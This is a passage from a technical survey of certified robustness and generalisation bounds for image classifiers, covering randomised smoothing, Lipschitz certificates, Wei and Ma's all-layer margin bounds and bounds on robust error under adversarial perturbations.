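Many bound-propagation results limit the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm) instead of the Euclidean length of the whole change (the ℓ₂ norm). Results in the two norms are hard to compare because each method looks much stronger in the norm it was designed for. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that an earlier convex-region method, using the same small architecture, had certified more than 94% of examples against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel value. Their median ℓ₂ radius of 1.02 guarantees only 0.036 per pixel value, because changing all 784 values by the same amount has 28 times the ℓ₂ length of changing just one by that amount.

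### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies a modified classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs an ordinary network on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent answer. Let p_a be the probability of the most frequent class and p_b that of the runner-up. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, restate the standard theorem, which gives a certified ℓ₂ radius of

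(σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b) )

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p_a = 0.9 and p_b = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64.

This is another Lipschitz certificate. As Brau and colleagues explain, adding noise guarantees that Φ⁻¹ of each class's probability changes at a rate of at most 1/σ, for any underlying network. The gap between two classes' values can then close at a rate of at most 2/σ, and dividing the gap by this rate gives the formula. The noise limits the rate of change, as orthogonal matrices do in a specially built network, so smoothing also applies to networks whose own Lipschitz constant is very large or unknown.

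Nobody can compute p_a and p_b exactly, so they have to be estimated from samples, which makes the guarantee probabilistic. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies per certificate and allows a failure probability of 0.001. Even if all 10,000 copies receive the same label, we can conclude only that p_a is at least 0.9993, which caps the certified radius at about 3.2σ. A larger σ raises the cap but makes the noisy images harder to classify.

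Many recent systems first pass each noisy copy through a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, so that they can use a standard pretrained classifier. This adds computation. For ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* combines a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) certifies only 250 ImageNet images.

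### Certified accuracies

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, report some of the best recent results for deterministic ℓ₂ certificates. Their network uses only orthogonal matrices, shifts of the image and simple activations, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The table gives the percentage accuracies of their largest model on each data set, with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

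| Data set | Clean | Radius 36/255 | Radius 72/255 | Radius 108/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 | – |
| ImageNet, trained for a small radius | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, trained for a large radius | 41.0 | – | – | – | 22.4 |

These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a change of length 36/255 spread evenly over the image alters each value by less than one of its 255 steps. A change of the same length concentrated on a single value alters it by 36 steps. The certificate covers both cases and every other way of distributing the change.

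The new model improves certified accuracy, but it is far larger than the earlier models. At radius 36/255 on ImageNet, the best earlier model in the comparison, BRONet from 2025, reached 40.7% with 86 million parameters and extra generated training images. The new model gained half a percentage point with two billion parameters and no extra images. The gain at radius 1 is much larger, from 14.2% to 22.4%, but the earlier model there had only 51 million parameters. Brau and colleagues also cite a finding that doubling the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, so more data helps, but each further gain of that size would require doubling the data again.

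Radius 1 is a common choice in studies of smoothing, but Hu and colleagues compare their accuracies only with those of other deterministic methods, so the figures don't show which approach is stronger. Hedayatnia and colleagues claim new best certified accuracies against ℓ₂ changes on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Hu and colleagues point out that smoothing takes so much computation that most evaluations have used at most 1,000 images, and they consider even a failure rate below 0.1% unacceptable for security-critical uses. That seems too strict as a general rule, since taking more samples can reduce the remaining risk, but that risk does rule out an absolute guarantee.

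Deterministic certificates can also fail in software. Spectral norms are usually estimated with the power method, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early understates the Lipschitz constant and overstates the radius. Brau and colleagues describe a published certifier whose flaws led it to certify a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance. Underestimating L₁ would likewise overstate the radius in a certificate based on m, so the certificate needs a method that bounds the spectral norm from above.

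## Deriving a bound on test error from the margin

Wei and Ma derive their bound on test error in two steps. They first show that any margin function gives such a bound, as long as the class of margin functions is not too complex. They then show that the complexity of the all-layer margins for a class of deep networks is no more than the sum of the complexities of the separate layers. The all-layer margin improves on other margins in this second step, which takes only a few lines to prove.

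### From a margin function to an error bound

Each classifier in a class has its own margin function g, which is zero on the examples it gets wrong and positive on the rest. Wei and Ma measure the richness of these functions with a strict kind of covering number. At accuracy ε, the list must contain, for every g, a function that stays within ε of g on every possible example. They assume that the logarithm of this covering number is at most C²/ε² for some complexity C. With high probability, every classifier in the class that makes no training errors then satisfies

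test error ≲ (C / √n) · √( mean of 1/g² ) · log² n

The mean is over the training examples, and ≲ also leaves out a term of order (log n)/n. Apart from the logarithm, this is the linear bound with C in place of ‖w‖ and g in place of the output margin.

The proof replaces the count of errors with a smooth curve. The count jumps from 1 to 0 as soon as g becomes positive, so approximating g closely doesn't guarantee an accurate count. The curve is twice the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds √β · g, so it equals 1 at g = 0 and falls gradually as g grows. A larger β makes it fall faster. At g = 0.5, its value is about 0.32 for β = 4 and 0.05 for β = 16. The curve never lies below the error count, so its average over new examples is at least the test error.

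For smooth curves, Wei and Ma adapt a 2010 result by Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari. The curve's average over new examples is at most 1.5 times its average over the training examples, plus a multiple of βC² log² n / n. A steeper curve makes the first term smaller and the second term larger. The curve is at most a constant times 1/(βg²) on a training example, so the total has the form a/β + bβ. Its smallest value is 2√(ab), which is the bound above with log n in place of log² n, so the simplified theorem is looser than its proof requires. The best β depends on the training data, so the full proof covers a grid of values, as it does for the layer weights α_i.

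### Why similar networks have similar margins

The bound is useful for m only if the all-layer margins of a class of networks have small covering numbers. They do, because a small change to the layers changes m only slightly.

Let F and F̂ be two networks with k layers each. Let Δ_i be the largest value of ‖f_i(h) − f̂_i(h)‖ / ‖h‖ over all inputs h to layer i. For two linear layers, this is the spectral norm of the difference between their weight matrices. On every example,

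|m for F − m for F̂| ≤ √( Δ₁² + … + Δ_k² )

To prove this, take the smallest perturbations δ₁, …, δ_k that make F misclassify the example, and record the values h₁, …, h_k that the perturbed network produces. Then choose perturbations that make F̂ produce exactly the same values:

δ̂_i = δ_i + ( f_i(h_{i−1}) − f̂_i(h_{i−1}) ) / ‖h_{i−1}‖

The added term offsets the difference between the two layers. If layer i of F̂ receives h_{i−1}, its perturbed output is h_i, the same input the next layer would have received in F. Repeating this at each layer gives the same wrong final scores as before. Each added term has length at most Δ_i, so m for F̂ exceeds m for F by at most √(Δ₁² + … + Δ_k²). Swapping the two networks gives the same inequality in the other direction.

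In the scalar chain with weights 2 and 3 and input 1, m is 2 because the smallest perturbation is δ₁ = −2, which brings the first layer's output to zero. If the weights change to 1.9 and 3.2, the first layer outputs 1.9 instead of 2, so the construction adds 0.1 to δ₁ and the perturbed output is again zero. The second layer maps zero to zero in both networks, so it needs no correction. The new m is therefore at most 1.9, which is its exact value. This is a change of 0.1, and the inequality allows up to 0.22.

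The output margin can change far more than the all-layer margin m. In a chain of ten scalar layers, raising every weight from 2 to 2.1 increases the output margin from 1,024 to 1,668, but increases m only from 2 to 2.1. The extra perturbation at each layer cancels that layer's error before it reaches the next layer, so no product of spectral norms arises.

The robust radius fails this test even for a single scalar layer. Let F(x) = wx, with x = 1 and the label +1. If w is 0.001, the prediction is correct and stays correct until x falls to zero, so the robust radius is 1. If w is −0.001, the prediction is wrong and the radius is 0. Changing the weight by 0.002 therefore changes the radius by 1, but it changes m by only 0.001, from 0.001 to 0.

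The robust radius is still useful for error bounds, since the linear bound is based on it. But a good list of approximations for each layer does not automatically give a good list for the radius, so deep networks need a different kind of proof, such as the one by Sokolić and colleagues.

A margin at one hidden layer has the same problem. In a chain whose weights w₁ and w₂ start out positive, suppose only the first layer's output can be perturbed. As w₂ passes from just above zero to just below it, this margin drops from w₁ to 0. Allowing a perturbation after the second layer removes the jump, because a tiny perturbation there can flip the prediction when w₂ is close to zero. Every layer with learned weights therefore needs its own perturbation.

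### Adding the layers' complexities

Choosing the nearest function from each layer's list gives an approximation of the whole network. The number of possible combinations is the product of the list sizes, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. For example, three layers with ten functions each give 1,000 combinations. If layer i's list has accuracy ε_i, then by the inequality above, the m of the chosen combination is within √(ε₁² + … + ε_k²) of the original network's m.

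Suppose that the logarithm of layer i's covering number is at most C_i²/ε_i². The richer layers should get the coarser lists. The best choice is

ε_i² = ε² · C_i / (C₁ + … + C_k)

These squares add up to ε², and the logarithm of the number of combinations is at most (C₁ + … + C_k)²/ε². For two layers with complexities 4 and 1, the bound is 25/ε². It would be 34/ε² if both layers had equally fine lists.

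The complexity of m is therefore the sum of the layer complexities. Substituting it into the general bound gives Wei and Ma's main result, for networks with no training errors:

test error ≲ ( (C₁ + … + C_k) / √n ) · √( mean of 1/m² ) · log² n

Adding similar layers makes the first factor grow linearly with depth. The bound otherwise depends on depth only through m, and the theorem does not rule out a tiny m in a deep network. The result therefore removes the explicit exponential dependence on depth but does not guarantee that the bound grows slowly with depth for every network.

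### Faster rates and training errors

The bound belongs to a family with one member for each positive whole number q:

test error ≲ ( (C₁ + … + C_k) / √n · (mean of 1/m^q)^{1/q} )^{2q/(q+2)} · q log² n

With q = 2, the outer exponent is 1 and the bound falls as 1/√n. With q = 6, the exponent is 1.5 and the bound falls as 1/n^{3/4}. As q grows further, the rate approaches 1/n.

A larger q also gives more weight to small margins. Suppose the complexities divided by √n come to 0.01 and every example has m = 0.5. Without the factor q log² n, the bound is 0.02 with q = 2 and 0.0028 with q = 6. If m falls to 0.05 on one per cent of the examples, both values rise to about 0.028, and restoring the factor makes the bound with q = 6 worse. A network therefore gets the faster rates only if it fits nearly every training example with a comfortable margin.

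These versions all require zero training error, since a misclassified example has m = 0 and makes 1/m infinite. A more general version takes the mean only over correctly classified examples and adds 1.5 times the training error, so a network that gets 4% of its training examples wrong has 6 percentage points added to its bound. The proof would also allow a correct prediction with a tiny m to be counted as an error. This adds at most 1.5/n to the bound per example, because the smooth curve never exceeds 1, and it could add much less than including a huge value of 1/m² would.

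### Bounds for actual networks

Applying the theorem to a network requires a complexity for each weight matrix. Consider d × d matrices with Frobenius norm at most B. Such a matrix has at most 9B²/ε² singular values, the factors by which it stretches its separate directions, above ε/3. Removing all the smaller ones changes the matrix by at most ε/3 in spectral norm. Describing what remains takes on the order of d numbers per direction, so the logarithm of the covering number is about dB²/ε², up to a logarithmic factor. The complexity is therefore about

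√(d log d) · B

Wei and Ma also derive a covering bound that uses the sum of the absolute values of the matrices' entries. This avoids the factor √d and helps when few entries are large. Their theorem uses whichever complexity is smaller. Both complexities can be defined using a matrix's distance from a reference matrix instead of from zero, as long as the reference is fixed before the training data are drawn. The initial weights are a natural choice.

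For smooth activations, Wei and Ma replace m with a lower bound that they can compute from the network. For each weight matrix i, let

κ_i = (length of the layer's input) · (norm of the Jacobian from the layer's output to the scores) / (output margin) + ψ_i

The first term is the share of the output margin that a perturbation of length 1 at that layer would use up if the network were linear in the perturbations. The term ψ_i covers the error in that approximation. Up to a constant factor, m is at least 1/√(κ₁² + … + κ_r²) for a network with r weight matrices. Writing a_i for the complexity of matrix i, the bound with q = 2 becomes

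test error ≲ ( Σᵢ (mean of κ_i²)^{1/3} · a_i^{2/3} )^{3/2} · log² n / √n

The unusual exponents come from choosing the best layer weights α_i. Suppose one layer has complexity 1 and κ = 9, while another has complexity 9 and κ = 1. Substituting the lower bound on m directly into the simpler theorem gives (1 + 9) · √(81 + 1), or about 91, before dividing by √n. The formula with the optimised α_i gives about 25, because a layer adds little to the bound if it is sensitive but simple, or complex but insensitive.

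A rigorous lower bound on m has to include ψ_i, which sums over many pairs of layers and makes the bound much smaller. In a network of ten scalar layers with weight 2, input 1 and identity activations, the true m is 2. Ignoring ψ_i gives an estimate of 0.63, but including it gives 0.008, and the constants in the full proof reduce this by at least another factor of 8. For one matrix in the middle of this network, a single part of ψ_i adds 99 terms of one half each. The number of terms grows polynomially with depth, which is far slower than exponential growth but still enough to make the bound loose.

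ReLU networks have no such formula, because the derivative of ReLU jumps at zero and the proof needs derivatives that change gradually. Wei and Ma therefore state the ReLU bound directly in terms of m, with perturbations only after the linear layers. This avoids the losses in ψ_i, but m is hard to compute or to bound tightly from below.

### The size of the bound

Wei and Ma report no numerical value for any of their bounds. Suppose the layer complexities sum to 50 and m is 0.5 on each of 50,000 training examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. The sum divided by m is 100, and dividing by √50,000 gives 0.45. Multiplying by log² n, which is about 117, raises the bound to roughly 52, or 5,200%. Using the sharper factor log n instead gives 4.8, or 480%. Ignoring constant factors, reducing the bound to 100% would take about two million examples with log n and two billion with log² n.

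A sum of 50 is also optimistically low, because a single layer of width 512 already has a complexity of about 57 when its weights have moved a Frobenius distance of 1 from their initial values.

For a fully connected ReLU network of this width, better training does not solve the problem. Let D be the total Euclidean distance that training moved the weights. Returning them to their initial values flips the prediction on every example that the initial network gets wrong, so m, the length of the smallest weight change that flips the prediction, is at most D on those examples. The layer complexities, in their Frobenius form, sum to at least √(d log d) · D, so the ratio of that sum to m is at least √(d log d), or about 57, whatever D is.

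An untrained network with ten classes gets about nine in ten examples wrong. With 50,000 examples, the bound is therefore at least 0.24 before logarithms and constants, and at least 2.6 when multiplied by the factor log n. The other form of complexity could give a lower bound, but only if training changes relatively few weights. The bound could also be lower if training starts from a reference network that already classifies most examples correctly, since returning to it would not flip those predictions.

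The theorem therefore does not give usable error rates for networks like these. It is useful because it identifies a quantity, the layer complexities divided by m, that controls test error without a product of norms. Experiments are needed to determine whether that quantity tracks the test error of real networks.

### Comparison with the earlier Jacobian bounds

*Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) builds on the earlier PAC-Bayes argument about random noise in the weights. That argument applies most directly to the noisy network. A guarantee for the original network also requires showing that the noise has little effect on new examples.

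Nagarajan and Kolter solve this with a list of conditions, ordered by layer, that together make a network resistant to noise at a given input. They prove that if the conditions hold on the training data, they also hold on most new data. One condition requires the pre-activations, the values that enter each ReLU, to stay away from zero, because a little noise can otherwise switch a unit on or off. As a result, the bound grows with the reciprocal of the smallest pre-activation, in absolute value, in the training data.

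This makes the bound very large in practice, as Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge. A network with 5,000 hidden units has 250 million pre-activations on 50,000 images. If these were independent standard normal values, the smallest absolute value would typically be around 5 × 10⁻⁹, and its reciprocal about 200 million. Nagarajan and Kolter attribute the problem to their choice of conditions and hope better ones will fix it. The all-layer margin avoids the problem in ReLU networks because a unit that switches on or off affects m only if it helps flip the prediction.

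Wei and Ma (2019), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, avoided the problem of small pre-activations by using smooth activations. They changed the loss so that an example also counts as an error if its hidden-layer lengths or Jacobian norms are well above the largest values in the training data. This leaves the training loss unchanged and prevents the new loss from changing abruptly anywhere, so it can be covered. But the added conditions themselves depend on the hidden layers, so the proof needs further conditions on the Jacobians between every pair of layers.

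The simplified version of that 2019 bound contains σ/γ + r³σ², where σ is the largest Jacobian norm, γ is the output margin and r is the number of weight matrices. With ten matrices, σ = 2 and γ = 0.5, the first term is 4 and the second is 4,000. Much of this gap comes from the simplification, since the full theorem treats each Jacobian separately.

The newer bound combines the training examples better than both 2019 results, which multiply the largest 1/γ, the largest hidden-layer length and the largest Jacobian norm, even if these come from three different examples. Suppose 1/γ is 10 and the product of the other two quantities is 1 on one example, and these values are swapped on another. Multiplying the separate maxima can give 100, although the product on each example is only 10. Using m also means only one quantity has to carry over from training data to new data, which is how Wei and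 Ma obtain rates faster than 1/√n. They say it is unclear whether the older techniques could do so.

The newer bound does not improve on the 2019 bound in every respect. The 2019 bound measures each weight matrix by the sum of the lengths of its rows, which is never larger than the measure in the newer bound. The newer proof is also simple only if m stays in the final formula. To derive the computable lower bound on m, Wei and Ma reuse the conditions on hidden layers and Jacobians from their earlier paper.

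### PAC-Bayes bounds from 2026

In the standard PAC-Bayes argument, as Yi and colleagues restate it, the weight noise has to be harmless only half the time, but for all inputs up to a given length at once. Covering all these inputs introduces the product of spectral norms. The all-layer margin instead considers the worst possible perturbation, but only at the training examples.

Yi and colleagues keep this argument but drop the usual assumption that every weight receives the same amount of noise. They describe the network's response to weight changes with a sensitivity matrix, and derive from it the noise that minimises the bound. Weights that matter less can then receive more noise, much as Wei and Ma use the α_i to treat layers differently. Particular forms of the matrix recover earlier bounds or give new ones for residual and convolutional networks. Yi and colleagues claim that these bounds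 match or improve on existing norm-based PAC-Bayes bounds, but this leaves open how they compare with a bound based on m.

A good starting point may matter more than a refined treatment of the noise. In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) build a network whose initial weights carry out a known algorithm for measuring the statistics of an image texture. They then fine-tune it, keeping the weights within a distance R of their initial values. Under a condition on how stable the nearby networks are, their bound on the gap between training and test error is proportional to R divided by the square root of the number of examples. Halving R therefore tightens the bound as much as quadrupling the number of examples. A good starting point could be used in the same way in Wei and Ma's theorem, through its reference matrices.

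### Can uniform convergence explain deep learning?

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, raise a more basic objection to uniform convergence, the method behind nearly all these bounds. They construct classification problems in which linear classifiers and neural networks trained by gradient descent have test error below some small ε. Even when they apply uniform convergence only to the classifiers that gradient descent produces, the resulting bound on the gap between training and test error is larger than 1 − ε. The thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* stresses that this result holds for the tightest possible two-sided bound, which limits the gap in both directions, so choosing a smaller class of classifiers cannot help.

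A linear example shows how this can happen. Each input has two parts: a weak signal, which is a fixed vector of length 0.022 multiplied by the label, and random noise of length about 1 spread over 100,000 coordinates. The classifier's weights are the sum of 1,000 training inputs, each multiplied by its label, which is the direction of one gradient step from zero. On a new example, the signal contributes 0.5 towards the correct answer, and the noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The classifier therefore gets about three in ten million new examples wrong.

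Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example gives a data set that was exactly as likely as the original. On each of its examples, the signal still contributes 0.5, but the reversed noise contributes about −1 because the classifier has partly memorised the original noise, so the classifier gets all 1,000 wrong. A uniform guarantee has to hold for this classifier on almost every likely data set, including this one, where its error is 100% and its test error is nearly zero. The guarantee's bound on the gap between the two errors must therefore be close to 1.

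Wei and Ma's theorem is one-sided. It limits only how far the test error can exceed a quantity computed from the training data, so the two-sided result does not directly rule it out. But the theorem's linear counterpart is also weak here. The classifier has a norm of about 39 and output margins of about 1.5 on the original training set, which gives a linear bound of about 0.82 before constants. Since m equals the output margin here, substituting m for it does not change the bound.

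*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can be the wrong tool for explaining deep learning even though it is known to be necessary for learnability. Learnability applies to a whole learning problem and requires success on every distribution of data. Deep learning concerns a particular algorithm on a particular distribution, and the algorithm can do well there without uniform convergence.

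A more serious limitation of the objection is that its constructions use gradient descent without explicit regularisation. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* concedes that uniform convergence might still work with a penalty such as weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. Wei and Ma's training algorithm allows for such a penalty, so the objection does not establish that uniform convergence fails for the networks their algorithm produces. The lower limit of 0.24 computed above still applies with weight decay, because it holds however far the weights have moved.

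## Extending the bound to attacked and altered inputs

The bounds on test error so far apply to new, unaltered examples. An attacker may change each one slightly, so a robust classifier must classify every permitted version correctly. Let B(x) be the set of inputs an attacker may substitute for x, such as all inputs within Euclidean distance r. The robust error is the share of examples for which the classifier mislabels at least one input in B(x). Wei and Ma bound it by replacing the all-layer margin m with its smallest value over B(x), and the rest of their proof barely changes.

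### The adversarial all-layer margin

The new quantity is

m_adv(x, y) = min m(x′, y), over all x′ in B(x)

If the network misclassifies any permitted input, m is zero there, so m_adv is zero too. If it classifies every permitted input correctly, m is positive at each of them, and the minimum, m_adv, is also positive as long as the layers are continuous and B(x) is closed and bounded, as a ball is. So m_adv is zero on exactly the examples that count as robust errors, which makes it a margin function for the robust error.

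Suppose a linear classifier has weight vector (1, 0) and the input is (0.6, 0.8) with label +1. Then m is 0.6, the cosine of the angle between the input and the weight vector. An attacker who can move the input by 0.3 can turn it up to 17 degrees further from the weight vector, which lowers the cosine to 0.33, so m_adv is 0.33. An attacker who can move the input by 0.6 can put it on the separating plane, so m_adv is zero.

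In the clean proof, if the layers of two networks F and F̂ differ by at most Δ₁, …, Δ_k, their values of m differ by at most D = √(Δ₁² + … + Δ_k²). Wei and Ma show that the same holds for m_adv. Let x* be the permitted input at which m is smallest for F. Then

m_adv for F̂ ≤ m for F̂ at x* ≤ m for F at x* + D = m_adv for F + D

The first step holds because x* is a permitted input but may not be the worst one for F̂. The second step applies the earlier inequality. Swapping the networks gives the other direction.

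The proof works without locating the worst input x* or tracking how it moves when the weights change, but the earlier inequality must hold at every possible input, because x* is usually not in the training set. Wei and Ma's strict covering number ensures that the inequality holds everywhere by requiring a good approximation on all inputs.

A list of approximations for the layers therefore works as well for m_adv as for m, and the bound has the same form. For networks with no robust training errors,

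robust test error ≲ ( (C₁ + … + C_k) / √n ) · √( mean of 1/m_adv² ) · log² n

If every training example resembled the one above, allowing changes of length 0.3 would make the bound 1.8 times as large. The layer complexities C_i stay the same because they describe the weights, not the inputs. As in the clean case, a more general version adds 1.5 times the robust training error and takes the mean over the remaining examples.

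### Measuring the worst case in a neighbourhood

For networks with smooth activations, Wei and Ma again replace the margin with the layer sensitivities κ_i. The robust bound uses κ_i^adv, the largest value of κ_i at any input in B(x):

robust test error ≲ ( Σᵢ (mean of (κ_i^adv)²)^{1/3} · a_i^{2/3} )^{3/2} · log² n / √n

where a_i is the complexity of weight matrix i. Like the clean bound, it has no explicit exponential dependence on depth.

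Taking the maximum separately for each layer makes the bound somewhat looser. Suppose a network with two weight matrices has sensitivities 9 and 1 at one permitted input, and 1 and 9 at another. At either input, the square root of the sum of their squares is about 9.1. Combining the two maxima gives about 12.7, although no single input has a sensitivity of 9 for both matrices. With r matrices, the combined value is at most √r times the largest value at any single input.

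Calculating κ_i^adv exactly is hard because B(x) contains infinitely many inputs and κ_i can have many local peaks. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the input in the direction that increases the loss and pulls it back into B(x) whenever it leaves. Any input found this way gives only a lower bound on κ_i^adv, and an input with a high loss may not be where layer i is most sensitive. Attacks also understate the robust training error, and both underestimates make the bound look smaller than it is.

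For Euclidean attacks, a lower bound on m at the clean input gives a valid lower bound on m_adv without any search. Let L₁ be the Lipschitz constant of the first layer, and suppose some perturbations cause an error at x′, a permitted input at distance at most r from x. Changing only the first perturbation makes the first layer's output at x match its perturbed output at x′, and the later layers then produce the same error. Adding up the sizes gives

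m_adv ≥ ( m · ‖x‖ − L₁ · r ) / ( ‖x‖ + r )

With ‖x‖ = 10, L₁ = 2, m = 0.05 and a permitted distance of r = 0.1, m_adv is at least 0.030. The lower bound reaches zero at r = 0.25, the certified radius from the earlier formula m‖x‖/L₁, so this approach works only for attacks smaller than that radius.

### Other bounds on robust error

Two 2018 papers bound substitutes for the worst-case loss. Khim and Loh transform the network into a new function whose loss on the clean input is at least the original network's worst loss in the input's neighbourhood. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett construct their substitute for networks with one hidden layer, using semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation. Both bounds depend on products of the weight matrices' norms.

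A substitute loss may be much larger than the loss it replaces. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, add that bounds that use a substitute loss do not limit the gap between robust training error and robust test error, because their training term is the substitute loss and not the loss that adversarial training minimises.

Xiao and colleagues work with the true worst-case loss instead. The Rademacher complexity of a class of functions measures how well its members can match random signs on the training examples. A class that can match any pattern of signs can also fit noise, so its training error is a poor guide to its test error. The adversarial version applies this measure to the worst loss in each neighbourhood.

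The usual proofs approximate each layer while treating its inputs as fixed. An attacker, however, chooses the input based on the whole network, so the inputs to each layer also depend on the layers after it. Xiao and colleagues solve this problem by comparing two networks at a single permitted input, the worst one for whichever network has the higher worst-case loss. At that input, the networks' ordinary losses differ by at least as much as their worst-case losses do.

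This is essentially the step Wei and Ma take with x*. At that input, Wei and Ma compare all-layer margins, which differ by at most D, whereas Xiao and colleagues compare losses that depend on the networks' scores, and this brings back the product of norms.

For k fully connected layers of width at most d and a Euclidean attack of size ε, their bound on the robust generalisation gap is proportional to

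(B + ε) · d · √(k log k) · M₁ · … · M_k / √n

where B is the largest input length and M_i is a limit on the Frobenius norm of weight matrix i. With several classes, the bound is also divided by the output margin that the loss requires. The proof assumes that the activation doesn't stretch distances and maps zero to zero, as ReLU does, and that the loss is bounded and doesn't change too abruptly.

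Xiao and colleagues also prove that, for some activation and data set, the adversarial Rademacher complexity is at least proportional to (B + ε) · M₁ · … · M_k / √n. A better proof might therefore remove the factors of width and depth but not the product of norms. According to Wei and Ma, Yin and colleagues had already shown that this product is unavoidable when a proof combines Rademacher complexity with the output margin. The adversarial all-layer margin avoids this limitation because it depends on more than the scores.

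*PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023) extends the argument of Neyshabur and colleagues, which adds random noise to the weights. If a given change to the weights moves the scores only slightly at every input of length up to B + ε, it also moves the worst score in each neighbourhood only slightly. The new bound is the old one with B + ε in place of B. For ReLU networks it is proportional to

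(B + ε) · k · √( d log(dk) ) · (product of spectral norms) · √( Σᵢ ‖W_i‖²_F / ‖W_i‖² ) / ( γ√n )

where ‖W_i‖_F and ‖W_i‖ are the Frobenius and spectral norms of matrix i and γ is the output margin. A version for residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input, replaces each spectral norm in the product with that norm plus one.

The 2023 bound can be much smaller than the 2026 bound because it multiplies spectral norms. Suppose a network has five layers of width 512, each of which preserves lengths along ten directions and removes the rest. Every spectral norm is then 1 and every Frobenius norm is √10. Without constants and shared factors, the 2023 bound is about 2,200 and the 2026 bound is about 460,000.

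The 2023 paper evaluates its bound on VGG networks, a family of convolutional image classifiers, after adversarial training. The table compares the results with the clean bound of Neyshabur and colleagues for normally trained networks. Neither bound is close to a usable error rate.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean generalisation gap | 1.13% | 9.21% | 23.61% |
| Clean bound | 1.33 × 10⁴ | 1.34 × 10⁹ | 3.41 × 10¹¹ |
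| Robust generalisation gap | 9.67% | 51.41% | 78.82% |
| Robust bound | 3.23 × 10⁴ | 5.97 × 10¹⁰ | 1.66 × 10¹³ |

The bounds rank the data sets correctly, and the robust bound is larger than the clean one on every data set, about 45 times larger on CIFAR-10. For a small attack, replacing B with B + ε explains very little of this increase, so most of it must come from the adversarially trained network's larger weight norms or smaller margins.

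Wei and Ma's robust bound avoids these products. However, m_adv is never larger than m, so the lower limit of 0.24 derived earlier for a ReLU network of width 512, before logarithms and constants, also applies to this bound.

Wei and Ma claim, to the best of their knowledge, the first direct bound on the robust classification error of any network. Xiao and colleagues claim the first bound on the adversarial Rademacher complexity of deep networks. The claims are compatible because Wei and Ma bound the error without bounding the Rademacher complexity of the worst-case loss.

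However, Xiao and colleagues give an incomplete history of the problem. They divide earlier attempts into exact analyses of shallow networks and analyses of substitute losses in deep ones. Wei and Ma's theorem fits neither group because it bounds the true robust error of deep networks, and Xiao and colleagues don't cite it. A reader could easily conclude that nobody had directly bounded the robust error of deep networks before.

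### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training fits a network to attacked versions of its training examples. In robust overfitting, which Rice, Wong and Kolter described in 2020, the robust training error keeps falling while the robust test error rises. Xiao and colleagues cite an early result on CIFAR-10 in which a residual network finished training with nearly 100% robust accuracy on the training set but only 47% on the test set. More recent methods narrowed the gap, with about 80% on the training set and 60% on the test set.

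In one of their own experiments, they attacked a 19-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10 with PGD changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. Adversarial training brought the robust training error down to 0.02%, but the robust test error was 58.92%. The clean test error was 26.34%, compared with 10.45% after normal training. A small robust generalisation gap does not by itself show that a network is robust, since the normally trained network had a gap of zero with a robust error of 100% on both the training and test sets.

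Xiao and colleagues attribute the large robust gap to two factors in their bound, the attack and larger weights. The argument about the attack is weak. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an attack of 8/255 makes B + ε only about 3% larger than B. Most of the difference between their robust constant and the clean one they compare it with is a factor of d√(log k), which arises because the clean bound has a different proof. Comparing two upper bounds that may both be very loose also doesn't show what causes the gap.

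The evidence on weights is better. Across VGG networks of several depths, adversarial training consistently led to a larger product of weight norms, even when divided by the margin. Stronger weight decay reduced the norms and improved generalisation but made the training data harder to fit, and at a weight decay of 0.01 training failed completely. Xiao and colleagues suggest that networks with small weights may be unable to fit the attacked examples at all, but say testing this would take much larger experiments.

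Wei and Ma's theorem is consistent with robust overfitting. A network can correctly classify every permitted version of every training example and still have a tiny m_adv on many of the examples. Its robust training error is then zero, but the bound is large enough to allow a high robust test error. If m_adv halves on every example while the weights' complexities stay the same, the bound doubles but the training error doesn't change.

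The theorem does not explain why the robust test error rises, because an upper bound can allow an increase but cannot show that one will happen. It could offer a plausible account only if the ratio of the layer complexities to m_adv started growing at about the same time as the error. Wei and Ma do not report this ratio during training, and attacks alone could not show when it starts growing, because they give only an upper bound on m_adv.

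For networks that do not fit every attacked training example, much of the bound comes from the training error. At a robust training accuracy of 80%, this error adds 30 percentage points to the bound, apart from the margin term. The actual robust test error of such networks is about 40%.

More training data generally improves robust generalisation, but labels are often expensive, so it is worth asking what a network can learn from unlabelled examples.

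### Self-training with altered inputs

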